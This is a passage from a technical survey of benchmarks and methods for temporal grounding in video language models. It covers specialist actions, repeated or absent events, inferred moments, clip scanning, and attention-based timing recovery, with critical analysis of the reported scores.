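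Training Qwen3.5 on about 93,000 captions raised its right-hand score to 42.0%, but its left-hand score stayed at 40.0%. Errors in the training captions don't seem to explain the difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote most of the captions from human notes and marked regions. An audit of 200 captions found a made-up role for the left hand in about 8% and for the right hand in about 10%.

### Naming a specialist action

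VideoNet tests whether models can tell if a clip shows a specific action, such as a steppage gait, a Biellmann spin or a double crochet. The clips that don't match show closely related actions, such as a different kind of basketball dunk. GPT-5 scored 71.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.8%, while guessing would score 50%. Non-experts scored 69.1%, so at first glance the best model was about as good as an ordinary viewer.

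Three example clips of the action raised people's accuracy by 13 points, to about 82%, while the same kind of help raised the models' accuracy by only two or three points. Unlike people, the models evidently learned little from the examples about what to look for.

One reason may be that the models rely on the scene more than the movement. GPT-4.1 scored 64.3% with a single frame from the middle of the clip, 69.0% with one frame per second and 69.8% with two frames per second, so most of its advantage over guessing came from a single frame.

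Yadav and colleagues also used Gemini 2.5 Flash to find training clips by asking it for the start and end of each event, such as a skateboarding trick. They say that it located the tricks very well but struggled to name them, and suggest that it used speech and scene changes as cues. They give no score for this, but it fits the rest of the evidence, because finding every trick in a video is much easier than finding the one laser flip among them.

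### Timing events in five specialised fields

AnyGroundBench requires models to give the start and end times of events in specialised videos. The animal videos show wildlife and laboratory mice. The industrial videos show people assembling a model motorbike or repairing circuit boards, filmed from the worker's viewpoint. The sports videos include volleyball, gymnastics and amateur American football, and the surgical videos cover open and keyhole operations. The public-security videos come from surveillance cameras and dashcams. Queries can be as technical as "Needle holders during closure". The average event lasts 7.5 seconds in a 47-second video.

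Otsubo and colleagues tested 23 models. The table gives R1@0.5 in percent for nine of them, without any examples or training.

| Model | Animal | Industry | Sports | Surgery | Public security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4 | 11.2 | 29.4 | 38.4 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.5 | 13.6 | 27.6 | 21.8 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o | 9.6 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 27.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.4 | 7.1 | 17.2 | 29.2 | 42.8 |
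| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.8 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 23.1 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1 | 26.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 15.3 | 9.5 | 3.1 | 22.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.2 | 7.7 | 4.9 | 21.3 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored between 61% and 76% on the corrected everyday test sets, scores between 23% and 41% here. Each field has only 157 to 250 test queries, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The 32-frame limit on the newer GPT models probably lowered their scores most in surgery, where the videos are longest.

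Public security looks like the easiest field, partly because its clips average only 16 seconds. In a 16-second clip, answering with the whole video reaches an IoU of 0.3 for any event that lasts about five seconds or more. GPT-6 Astra scores 76.0% at R1@0.3 in this field but 16.4% at R1@0.7, so it usually finds roughly the right part of the clip but seldom the event's exact start and end.

On industrial footage, Gemini's score fell with each release after 2.5 Pro, from 26.6% for 2.5 Pro to 16.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, 13.0% for 3.1 Pro, 8.9% for 3.5 Flash and 7.1% for 3.8 Flash. Some of these are cheaper Flash models, but that doesn't explain 3.1 Pro's lower score. The overall drop, from 45 to 12 correct answers out of 169, is too large to be chance.

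Models also time events less accurately when they must draw a box around the subject in the same answer. In a second task that asked for both, GPT-6 Astra's mIoU for the times alone fell from 32.4% to 17.3% on sports, and it fell in the other four fields too. Someone who needs both would do better to ask for the time first. When Otsubo and colleagues cut the video down to the event beforehand, the model's boxes reached an average IoU of 0.3 on 97.5% of the animal queries, but on only 58.3% of the sports queries, where many players appear together.

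There is no human score to compare these results with. The published annotator agreement, 91% overall, measures whether a second person accepted an annotation, so it doesn't show how closely two experts would agree on when a scratch begins.

### Examples, better prompts and training

Each field has 410 to 583 training queries, which Otsubo and colleagues used in several ways. The simplest was to show the model two solved examples, chosen for their similarity to the test video and query. They also tried GEPA, a method in which a model reviews its own answers to training queries and rewrites the prompt. For the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, they added supervised training on the correct answers, followed by reinforcement learning with IoU as the main reward. The table again gives R1@0.5 in percent.

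| | Animal | Industry | Sports | Surgery | Public security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no help | 24.8 | 13.0 | 10.4 | 23.1 | 39.0 |
| with two examples | 23.6 | 16.0 | 20.2 | 28.7 | 50.0 |
| with a rewritten prompt | 24.2 | 28.4 | 21.5 | 31.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no help | 11.5 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 16.0 |
| with two examples | 19.7 | 8.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 | 37.6 |
| with a rewritten prompt | 11.5 | 7.1 | 6.1 | 28.2 | 22.0 |
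| after supervised training | 12.1 | 2.4 | 6.8 | 22.2 | 40.4 |
| after reinforcement learning as well | 23.6 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 44.4 | 52.4 |

Rewriting the prompt to define the event and state how long such events usually last more than doubled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on industrial and sports footage. On industrial footage, this put it slightly above the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since a prompt can't improve a model's perception, the newer models' poor results there probably come in part from how they interpret a bare request. On animal footage, neither the examples nor the new prompt helped Gemini at all, which would fit a perception problem.

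Examples helped far more here than in VideoNet, where models gained two or three points, perhaps because the tasks differ. A VideoNet example helps only if the model learns what the action looks like, whereas an example in a timing task also reveals the usual length and position of an event, much as one worked example did in the test on contact and release frames. A baseline that reused an example's times would show how much of the gain comes from this information.

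After training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed an untrained GPT-6 Astra in surgery (44.4% against 38.4%) and public security (52.4% against 44.0%). Qwen was better at finding the right stretch of video, but the two models were about level at R1@0.7 in both fields. In sports, full training improved Qwen no more than two examples did, and on industrial footage nothing raised its score above 11%. A few hundred labelled queries can be well worth collecting, but the benefit depends so much on the footage that a test on a small sample should come first.

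### Finding the fault in a generated scene

Human reviewers have noted flaws in the scenes of MTAVG-Bench 2.0, which come from video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3.1. In one scene, two characters should hold each other's gaze during a tense confrontation, but their eyes keep drifting. Each frame may look normal on its own, so this is a subtle event in the strict sense.

For the timestamp task, the evaluator must name the main fault, say when it occurs and explain its choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested only Gemini 3.1 Pro, which named the right fault in 60.6% of cases and gave the right time in 60.9%. Its explanations scored 83.8% for consistency. The team concludes that the model can produce plausible reasons but struggles to link them to a specific moment.

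The results support a narrower conclusion. GPT-5.4 scored consistency by judging whether the explanation supported the answer Gemini had chosen, so a well-argued wrong answer gets full marks. The fair comparison is between naming the fault and timing it, and Gemini did equally well at both. Two human experts working independently agreed on the fault in 84.1% of cases, so Gemini had room to improve, at least on naming.

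The paper's main text doesn't specify how close an answer must be to the correct time to count as right. This matters because a random guess in an eight-second scene has about a one-in-four chance of landing within a second of the correct time.

### Logging behaviour for research

Scientists who study behaviour often have trained people watch recordings and log when each behaviour starts and stops. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a benchmark on how young children interact without words, describes this coding as slow, expensive and a common bottleneck. The task suits a model that can ground events in time, but few studies have measured how closely a general model's times match a human coder's.

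Research on micro-actions, which are small spontaneous movements such as tilting the head, illustrates the gap. *MAC 2026* (2026), a research competition, has one track in which systems must find the start and end of every micro-action, and a separate track that tests whether multimodal language models can recognise, compare and explain the movements. *MA-Bench* (2026) likewise tested 23 models with questions about 1,000 videos and found substantial weaknesses with subtle motion. *Recognition-Conditioned Reasoning* (2026) reports that models describe a movement fluently but then often choose the label of a similar one. It therefore prompts the model to rule out the most likely look-alike before choosing a label.

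Researchers have tested models more directly on footage of laboratory animals. In *Rodent-Bench*, Heap, Casado Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max annotate rodent footage, and concluded that none was good enough to use even as an assistant. The models did modestly well on some datasets, notably at detecting grooming, but had trouble dividing a recording into segments, handling long recordings and telling similar states apart.

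Heap and colleagues report several measures besides the share of seconds labelled correctly, and these are essential for rare behaviour. If a mouse grooms for 5% of a recording, a model that never labels grooming can still get 95% of the seconds right. Its F1 for grooming is zero, which lowers the average F1 across behaviours.

On AnyGroundBench's animal queries, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash score within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gives little reason to expect newer models to do better.

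Some researchers avoid asking models for times at all. *Preliminary Use of Vision Language Model Driven Extraction of Mouse Behavior* (2025), a study of fear in mice, found that Qwen2.5-VL could hardly estimate a video's length in seconds, let alone label each second. The researchers therefore gave it one second of video at a time and asked for the main behaviour. The time of each clip is already known, so the model can't misreport it. But because each second gets only one label, the method misses a scratch lasting a third of a second if the mouse walks for the rest of that second, and it counts two scratches in the same second as one.

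As in AnyGroundBench, instructions matter in *Toward video-LLM driven workflow for behavioral segmentation and scoring in mice*, where mice reach for a drop of water and Gemini judges whether each attempt succeeds. The researchers compared Gemini's answers with human labels on ten trial videos and revised their instructions until its answers matched the labels. The instructions raised accuracy by 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also improved the detection of failed attempts, but the gain for successful ones was too small to be sure of. At its default of one frame per second, Gemini has only six frames of a six-second trial in which to detect a paw touching the water.

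When footage shows several animals, a model must also identify which one is acting. *BehaviorVLM* (2026) uses one model to describe candidate segments for each of three mice in a cage and another to merge the descriptions into a timeline. In a one-minute example, the timeline for one mouse records another mouse chasing it from 16.8 to 19.1 seconds. A human coder would write a similar log, but one example isn't enough to judge the method's accuracy.

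*GazeBehavior Annotation Toolkit (GBAT)* (2026) uses the open model Tarsier2 to label the posture and hand actions of a child and caregiver in one short clip at a time. The model sometimes words the same label in two ways, such as "close and facing away" and "close but facing away". A program would count these as two behaviours unless someone merged them.

*A Deterministic Evidence Layer for Vision-Language Autism Screening from Naturalistic Home Video* (2026) comes closest to the human procedure. The prompt contains a glossary that defines each behaviour by what an observer can see, and four videos with the tables experts made from them. The model first proposes time intervals and describes what happens in each, then assigns a label from the glossary or marks the behaviour as typical. It outputs a table that gives the start and end of each interval and notes whether the behaviour was clearly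 visible. The researchers withhold the child's age so that expectations don't influence what the model reports.

Clinical scores are harder to predict. Clinicians use the ADOS-2, a standard autism assessment, to score a child's behaviour during a structured session. *Do Clinician-Scored Examples Help LLMs Code ADOS-2 from Hour-Long Transcripts?* (2026) had a vision-language model rate every 16-second segment of video from 0 to 4, then used the ratings to predict each child's total score. The predictions were off by about 4.8 points on average, slightly worse than the 4.73 from predicting the average score for every child.

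The model judgements were more useful within one recording. Software picked the four segments it ranked as most atypical in a child's video, and a model then rated them alongside four random segments from the same child, in shuffled order. Even a small model, Gemma-4-E4B, rated the selected segments half a point higher on a ten-point scale. This approach might help a clinician decide which parts of a long session to watch first. But the test compares a model with software, so it doesn't measure agreement with a human coder.

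## Events that repeat, never happen, or must be inferred

A researcher who logs a mouse's scratching needs the time of every scratch in a recording, or confirmation that there were none. The standard grounding tests don't check whether a model can provide either. *Retrieving Any Relevant Moments* (Ding, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares the main test sets and finds that Charades-STA, ActivityNet Captions and TACoS have one segment per query and no queries without a match. Prompts have the same limitation. For example, those in *TimeLens* request one start and one end, so a model that follows them can't report a second occurrence or indicate that the event is missing. The queries also describe the event directly, so the model never has to infer what to look for.

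### Events that happen more than once

In a soccer match, "a corner kick" may describe ten different moments. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a test from such queries in *Towards One-to-Many Temporal Grounding*. Each of its 320 queries matches 2 to 20 separate segments, 3.67 on average, in videos of about three and a half minutes.

Their main score, effective F1, is the usual F1 for matched segments, but an answer with the wrong number of segments gets zero. The table also gives the share of answers with the right number of segments, the ordinary F1 at an IoU of 0.5, and set IoU, which measures the overlap in total time. OMTG-4B is the team's own version of Qwen3-VL-4B with extra training.

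| Model | Right number | F1 | Set IoU | Effective F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMTG-4B | 55.6% | 65.4% | 61.2% | 43.7% |
| Seed-1.8 | 38.1% | 54.7% | 56.8% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.9% | 43.6% | 43.2% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.6% | 47.8% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| TimeLens-8B | 0.0% | 32.8% | 32.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.3% | 26.8% | 30.4% | 0.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro scores lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro only because it miscounts segments more often. It has higher F1 and set IoU, and on the queries where it gave the right number of segments, its F1 averages about 0.70, against 0.55 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those queries may be easier, but there is no evidence here that Gemini 3 Pro is worse at placing segments.

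The zeros for the open models overstate how badly they perform. Every query has at least two correct segments, so a model that always returns one gets the count wrong every time, even if that segment is accurate. If a query has *k* correct segments and the model returns only one of them, F1 is 2/(*k* + 1). Given the number of segments per query, a model that always returned exactly one correct segment would have an average F1 between about 40% and 55%. TimeLens-8B scores 39.1% at the lenient IoU threshold of 0.3, so it probably found just one correct segment for most queries.

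The other typical error is one long span that covers everything. Suppose a dog barks from 10 to 20, 22 to 32 and 34 to 44 seconds:

| Answer | Set IoU | F1 at IoU 0.5 | Right number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 s | 0.33 | 0.50 | no |
| 10–44 s | 0.88 | 0 | no |

The merged span scores higher on set IoU and the single bark scores higher on F1, so a benchmark that reports only one of these metrics will miss one of the errors. Some scoring rules don't penalise the merged span at all. *Diagnosing Long-Video Quantitative Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs via Enumeration and Counting* (2026) joins all the reference segments into one envelope before comparing, which it describes as a coarse check. Under that rule the answer 10 to 44 gets a perfect score, and it would still get one if the dog had barked only at the start and end of those 34 seconds.

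A model can also get the number of events right by luck. *TAG-Bench* (2026), a similar test for sounds, includes queries with one match as well as queries with several. On repeated sounds, Step-Audio-R1 gave the right number most often, for 13.2% of queries, but it also reported extra intervals for 33.2% of the sounds that occurred once. Gemini 3.1 Pro got the number right for 7.0% of the repeated sounds. Xu and Tan's benchmark has no single-event queries, so it can't be used to detect whether a model splits one event into several. *TiTok* (2026) scores errors on both repeated and single events and combines the scores. In its comparison, ARC-Hunyuan always returns one segment, which is always the right number for events that happen once.

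Supervised training on 46,000 examples raised Qwen3-VL-4B's effective F1 from 0.2% to 34.8%, and reinforcement learning on another 10,000 raised it to 43.7%. The reward depended on the number of segments, their overlap, and whether the model's own running description of the video distinguished the repeated events. Much of the first gain must come from learning to answer with a list. OMTG-4B also learned from data that the same team built, which presumably reflected the team's convention for when two bursts of clapping count as one event, information the Gemini models did not have.

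Conventions also matter in Ding and colleagues' soccer test, which measures the share of second and later occurrences that a model recovers, averaged over strict IoU thresholds. Qwen3-VL models not trained on the data recovered at most 0.16%, and the best specialist model trained on it recovered 19.1%. But the researchers made most of the reference segments by adding fixed margins, set for each of 29 event types, to a single timestamp, so a model trained on those segments can learn the margins.

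*VTimeCoT* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tries to help existing models without any training. The software draws a progress bar with the time in seconds under every frame. A separate retrieval model, VideoCLIP-XL, compares the query with short clips of the video, and the software highlights the eight best matches on the bar. The language model decides when to call these tools, in up to three rounds, and sees 32 frames at a time.

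A test on QVHighlights asked models for every segment that fits the query. GPT-4o's R1@0.5 rose from 35.7% to 59.7%, and Qwen2-VL-7B's rose from 14.7% to 45.8%. GPT-4o's mIoU rose from 37.7% to 41.9% with step-by-step reasoning alone, to 49.4% with the progress bar, and to 54.5% with the highlights.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the baselines' low scores to missed segments. That is plausible, but only about a third of QVHighlights queries have more than one segment, and the scores combine them with the rest. The progress bar gave the largest single gain and would help a model time one event as much as several. The highlights are also imprecise. If the clips are eight seconds long and don't overlap, the best eight cover 64 seconds of a 150-second video, whether the event happens once, five times or never.

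### Events that never happen

When every event in a test is present, a model scores zero each time it declines to give a time and loses nothing by always giving one. The score therefore doesn't measure whether a model would invent a time for an absent event, and it slightly favours models that would. *Moment of Untruth* (2025) makes the same criticism of training, where methods learn only from queries that have a match. The GPT and Gemini models in Harari and colleagues' study did invent times, naming a frame for every clip that had no touch or release.

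*Learning to Refuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured this for grounding models with three kinds of false query. Some belong to a different video. Others are real queries in which GPT-5 mini changed one to three details, turning "A man pours water into a glass" into a man spilling water onto a table. An annotator wrote a final set of 100 near-miss queries by hand. The language models were instructed to decline if nothing matched.

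Each test set has as many true queries as false ones, so the published F1 scores for the two kinds are enough to work out how often each model declined:

| Model | Declined: query from another video | Declined: altered query | Declined: handwritten query | Declined a true query, handwritten set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeChat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VideoChat-R1 | 78% | 43% | 29% | 17% |
| the same after refusal training | 85% | 66% | 56% | 21% |
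| Time-R1 | 75% | 55% | 38% | 20% |
| the same after refusal training | 83% | 65% | 62% | 19% |

The first two columns use Charades videos. TimeChat gave a time for every false query, even the ones from another video. Time-R1 gave a time for 62 of the 100 handwritten false queries and VideoChat-R1 for 71, while each rejected about a fifth of the queries that did have an answer.

Lee and colleagues attribute TimeChat's behaviour to supervised training, because a model that has learned to copy answers of the form "from 10 to 20 seconds" keeps doing so regardless of the prompt. Time-R1 and VideoChat-R1 were trained with reinforcement learning instead and kept some ability to follow the new instruction, but they seem to rely on the general scene. On ActivityNet videos, Time-R1's F1, averaged over true and false queries, was 86.3% when three details of the query were wrong and 60.0% when only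 one was.

Some of the altered queries may describe events that do happen, because GPT-5 mini worked from a text description of the video. This can't be the main reason for the invented times, since the models did worse on the handwritten queries.

The refusal training in the table rewards a model with the IoU when the event exists and with a full point for declining when it doesn't. It also rewards explaining the mismatch and restating the query correctly. The choice of false queries mattered more than the reward. When the researchers trained Time-R1 only on queries from other videos, its average F1 on altered queries barely changed, from 70.5% to 70.0%. Refusal training changed the models' ordinary grounding scores by less than a point.

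Ding and colleagues gave general models a harder test, with 22,119 queries about soccer videos. In 51% of the queries, the event doesn't occur in the 150-second clip, although similar events do. The paper reports AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher "present" score to an event that occurs than to one that doesn't. Guessing gets 50%. Qwen3-VL scored 47.7% with 4 billion parameters and 57.8% with 32 billion. Specialist models trained on the data, with an added output for whether the event exists, reached 72% to 79%.

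Their F1 for declining is much less useful, because a program that answered "not present" to everything would score about 68%. The small Qwen model scores 11.5%, the large one 54.3%, and the best specialist 64.0%. The program that always declines would also get 51% on the benchmark's combined score for declining and locating, where the best system got 39.6%. A system's rate of correct refusals is hard to interpret without knowing how often it refuses wrongly.

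Unrelated videos are too easy a test when the goal is to check that a step in a procedure took place. *Detecting Missing Expected Events in Temporal Grounding with Opposite-Action Videos* (November 2026) pairs each query with an unrelated video, a video of the same object, and a video of the opposite action. Its main result is the difference between the detection rates on unrelated and opposite-action videos. This difference would be large for a model that recognises a door but not which way it moves.

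### Events the query doesn't describe

People often look for a moment they can't describe, and *RVG-Bench* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find such moments. In one query, the model must find the action that made a burglar fall. The answer is an earlier scene in which a boy pours water on the stairs, but the query mentions neither the boy nor the water. In other queries, the model must find the highest jump or the moment that explains a character's hesitation. The benchmark has 1,890 such queries about 1,255 videos. The videos average 108 seconds and the target segments average 9.5 seconds. More than half of the queries require the sound.

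Feng and colleagues tested 22 models under several conditions. By default, a model reasons and gives the times in one reply. In the two-step condition, it first describes the target moment without giving times, then uses that description to locate the moment. In the answer-supplied condition, it gets the correct description and only has to locate the moment. The table gives mIoU.

| Model | Default | Two-step | Answer supplied |
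|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | 49.6% | 44.6% | 59.1% |
| Seed2.0-Lite | 47.0% | 44.9% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.4% | 49.8% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.5% | 38.6% | 53.6% |
| TimeLens-8B | 30.1% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Average of 15 models | 26.9% | 27.0% | 36.8% |

Supplying the answer raises every model's score here by 9 points or more, so working out what to look for is part of the difficulty. Other difficulties remain, since even Gemini 3 Pro stays well short of a perfect score when it is told what to look for. The description also gives models extra detail to match against the video, so the gain somewhat overstates how much difficulty the reasoning adds.

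Splitting the task into two steps helps only models that write good enough descriptions. Gemini gained 5 points from this method, while Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash lost 5, probably because a wrong description in the first step makes the model search the wrong part of the video in the second.

GPT-5.5 received no sound, which may explain why it scored lower than Gemini 3 Pro. Without sound, Gemini's default score fell from 44.4% to 38.4%, level with GPT-5.5. Queries about causes were among the hardest for most models. Gemini scored 31.3% on them and 68.3% on queries that required comparison, such as finding the highest jump. People scored far higher than Gemini on causes (63.9%) and about the same on comparisons (69.4%).

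Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the test's queries and answer descriptions, and Gemini 3 Pro set the times. Annotators reviewed all 2,500 candidates, rejected 610 and corrected the times of 240 of those they kept, so most of the reference times are still Gemini 3 Pro's. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro gains the most when it receives the answer. It may also explain why two people who each marked the same 200 queries agreed more with each other (73.7% mIoU) than with the reference (65.3% on average).

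Feng and colleagues also sorted answers by the stage at which they went wrong. GPT-5.5 labeled the answers from four models. The figures are shares of all the answers it judged, including successful ones, and one answer can have several labels.

| Stage of the error | Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | Seed2.0-Lite | Seed2.0-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the query | 3.2% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 5.9% |
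| Missed or misperceived evidence | 13.8% | 20.9% | 16.7% | 15.5% |
| Faulty reasoning | 16.9% | 24.9% | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| Right event, wrong times | 34.6% | 33.2% | 38.6% | 29.0% |

Weaker models seem to fail at an earlier stage. With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, missed evidence accounted for 45% to 53% of the failures of three open models that accept audio, and for 80% of Video-R1-7B's failures. But that analysis counted only the earliest stage that failed, so an answer with both missed evidence and wrong times was counted as missed evidence. The two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

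The labels need caution because the judges read captions of the video instead of watching it, so they couldn't tell whether a model had missed a detail or the captions had. Gemini 3 Pro also judged its own answers. GPT-5.5 agreed with it on the main label for 80% of Gemini's answers and 70% of Qwen3-VL-8B's, which is fairly good, but both judges worked from the same captions and could share the same mistakes. Both found that wrong times were the most common error for these two models. However, that ranking pools all three conditions, and in one of them the model already had the answer, so timing was the most likely thing for it to get wrong. The wrong-time label also covers any answer that describes the right event but gives the wrong times, whether they are off by two seconds or a minute.

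The recall figures, which don't rely on a judge, are evidence of a timing problem. Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash reached an IoU of at least 0.3 on 68.0% of queries, compared with 78.5% for people on the 200-query sample. At an IoU of 0.7, the figures were 33.4% and 55.5%, so the gap roughly doubles when the start and end times must be more accurate.

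## How the model reports a time

A model that recognises an event can still write the wrong time for it, and its answer may then score zero, as if the model had missed the event. One way to separate these two failures is to keep the model the same and change what it has to report.

### Scanning a video with yes-or-no questions

Huang and colleagues never ask the model for a time. Their software asks it about one short clip after another and works out the time from the answers. On a 30-second video from Charades-STA, it goes through these steps:

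1. It places 12 clips evenly over the video, about 2.5 seconds apart, and takes three frames from each.
2. For each clip it asks "Does this clip show [the query]? Answer Yes or No." It doesn't use the written answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to "Yes" and "No" as its first word, and computes a score, P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)).
3. It keeps the three highest-scoring positions that are more than eight seconds apart.
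4. It scores eight more clips within eight seconds of each of these positions.
5. It rates each position by √(first score × best score nearby) and picks the highest. The best nearby clip becomes the centre of the answer.
6. It returns an eight-second window around that centre, because eight seconds is the average event length in the training data.

This takes 36 questions per query, while direct prediction takes one. The table compares the two methods on the original Charades-STA queries, using the same unmodified models.

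| Model | R1@0.5, direct prediction | R1@0.5, clip scanning |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 3.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.4% | 56.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 0.1% | 47.0% |
| mPLUG-Owl3-7B | 2.3% | 39.7% |

Some of the direct scores are low because the models gave unusable answers. InternVL2 mostly gave the whole video as its answer, and LLaVA-NeXT-Video failed to give two readable times for 69% of queries.

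The method depends on reading the model's probabilities, because its written answers alone leave out most of the information about which clips are relevant. In a check of 3,600 clips, Qwen2.5-VL answered "No" for 88.3%, although 27.9% of them lay inside the event, so its written answers would have missed about three quarters of the relevant clips. But the median score was 0.202 for clips inside the event and 0.042 for the others. The scores usually ranked the right clips above the wrong ones.

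The method also works without a fixed answer length. *REZE* (Li, Gou and Cai, 2026) scores every three-second clip in a similar way, smooths the scores, subtracts the video's average from each, and returns the stretch with the largest total. If six consecutive seconds score 0.1, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.33. Only the third and fourth seconds stay above zero after the subtraction, so those two seconds are the answer. Without the subtraction, every extra second would add to the total and the answer would always be the whole video.

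On Charades-STA, this raised Qwen2-VL-7B's mIoU from 6.5% to 51.5%. Returning the whole video for every query would score about 26%, far better than the model's direct answers. Li and colleagues also found that scanning beat direct prediction for all six models that can write times. Scanning was somewhat slower, with Qwen2.5-VL handling 0.27 queries per second compared with 0.41 for direct prediction.

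### How much the wording matters

Direct prediction is very sensitive to the prompt. In the five-prompt comparison by Huang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL scored highest, 37.0% at R1@0.5, when the prompt stated the video's length. Leaving out the length lowered the score to 27.3%, asking for whole seconds lowered it to 26.5%, and adding the time of every frame halved it.

The prompt that asked the model to reason before answering produced no readable times. Huang and colleagues limited answers to 32 tokens, or about two dozen words, so the model probably ran out of space before it reached the times. This explanation is simpler than theirs, which is that thinking about time stops the model from reporting it.

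Rewording the yes-or-no question made much less difference. Seven versions scored between 56.8% and 60.0% on the same 400 queries. The best scored two points higher than the standard wording, but the gain vanished on the full set of 3,720 queries. Rewording can shift the scores of all the clips in a video without changing which one ranks first, whereas a small change in a written answer can make it unreadable. The comparison isn't quite even, because the direct prompts differed in structure and the scanning questions differed only in phrasing.

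Older models were even more sensitive to wording. *On the Consistency of Video Large Language Models in Temporal Comprehension* (Jung, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) tested three wordings of the request for a time. One version of Video-LLaMA reached an R1@0.5 of 15.8% with the first wording and no more than 0.3% with the others. Three other models gave no usable times with at least one wording. In the same paper, GPT-4o's score on a small Charades-STA sample fell from 29% with 10 frames to 13% with 64. The prompt gave the number of frames and the interval between them, so GPT-4o may have miscounted when there were more frames.

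### Is the answer format the main problem?

Huang and colleagues conclude that when a model perceives the event, the bottleneck is how the task is posed and answered. Their comparison shows that a frozen model can hold much more information about timing than its written answer contains. It doesn't show that writing a time lowers scores by 28 to 50 points, because the direct method had several other disadvantages.

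The direct method received 16 frames with no times attached, so in a 30-second video the model had to work out from the total length that the ninth frame came from about 16 seconds. The scan received 36 frames in its first pass alone, and the software kept track of where each clip came from. Huang and colleagues cite another team's test in which Qwen2.5-VL used its native video input, with more frames and built-in timing information, and scored 53.6% on the same queries. Against that score, the scan leads by only 3.2 points. *TimeLens* reports 38.2% for the same model, which would make the lead about 19 points, so the measured gap depends heavily on who sets up the direct method.

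The 28.4% in the main comparison may also be too low. Huang and colleagues say they used the best of their five prompts, which scored 37.0% on the 400-query sample. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of almost nine points in a sample of that size, and 28.4% is much closer to the score of the prompt that left out the video's length. On the 400 queries, where both methods ran on the same videos, scanning scored 58.0% against 37.0% for the best prompt.

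The eight-second window used in scanning also gave information about event length. When the researchers instead set each window's length from the shape of the score curve, the result fell from 56.8% to 51.7%, so that information explains only a small part of the gain.

The 56.8% is reported as the best result on Charades-STA by any method without grounding training, but the comparison leaves out *Training-free Video Temporal Grounding using Large-scale Pre-trained Models* (2024), which also reported the best zero-shot score of its time on that set. Giving each clip five frames over a longer span raised the figure to 62.3%, while changing how the software processed the scores barely helped.

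Most errors that remain after scanning occur because the model fails to recognise the event. Qwen2.5-VL's chosen centre lay inside the event for 67.7% of Charades-STA queries. A window centred outside the event can't have an IoU above 0.5, so wrong positions account for about 32 of the 43 points by which the method falls short of 100%. For the query "one person opens the door", the true event scored 0.50 and a similar moment later in the video scored 0.56. Scores were typically this close when the model chose the wrong moment, and stronger models made fewer wrong choices.

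The problem is worse in the long cooking videos of TACoS, where scanning with Qwen2.5-VL reached only 13.0%. The 96 clips of the first pass included the event 91% of the time, but the selected centre lay inside it for only 27 to 39% of queries, depending on the model. Yet in a separate test on TACoS, Qwen2.5-VL scored the true clip above another clip from the same video in 80.5% of pairs. That accuracy is enough to find an event among a dozen clips when several are good, but not when there are only a few good clips among dozens of similar scenes.

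Scanning also does badly on short events. On ActivityNet Captions, the fixed window is far too long for events under ten seconds, and R1@0.5 for them was 3.3%. Adapting the window to the score curve raised this to 16.2%, which is still poor. Doubling the number of clips didn't help, because the model ranked short events badly however closely the clips were spaced. The method also couldn't find event boundaries. Asking whether the event starts in a given clip lowered its score by about 45 points. This fits the trouble general models have naming the frame where a hand lets go of an object.

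The gap between the two methods may also be closing. On ActivityNet, Li and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-VL's mIoU from 12.6% to 36.5% by scanning, but the newer Qwen3-VL reached 36.8% by writing the times itself. Qwen3-VL was probably trained on grounding data, so it may have learned the step that older models lacked. Neither score is impressive, since always answering with the whole video would get roughly 30% on this dataset.

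### What the model attends to before it answers

Du, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Know When Before Speaking*, tested the same idea by looking inside the model. A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that control how strongly each word draws on other parts of the input. They blocked the link between the query and the video in one head at a time and measured how far mIoU fell. Only a few heads mattered. These heads focused on the correct interval while the model read the query, but attention shifted to eye-catching, irrelevant parts of the video while it wrote the digits of its answer. *When Sounds Turn Heads* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in audio models, where attention falls on the right sound but the stated time is wrong.

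Du and colleagues then tried to recover the lost information. Their software averages the important heads' attention to each frame and compares it with the same heads' attention to a blank video, which removes biases such as always favouring the first frames. It then crops the video to the stretch with the most attention and asks the model again, unless the model seemed confident or its first answer already matched the attention.

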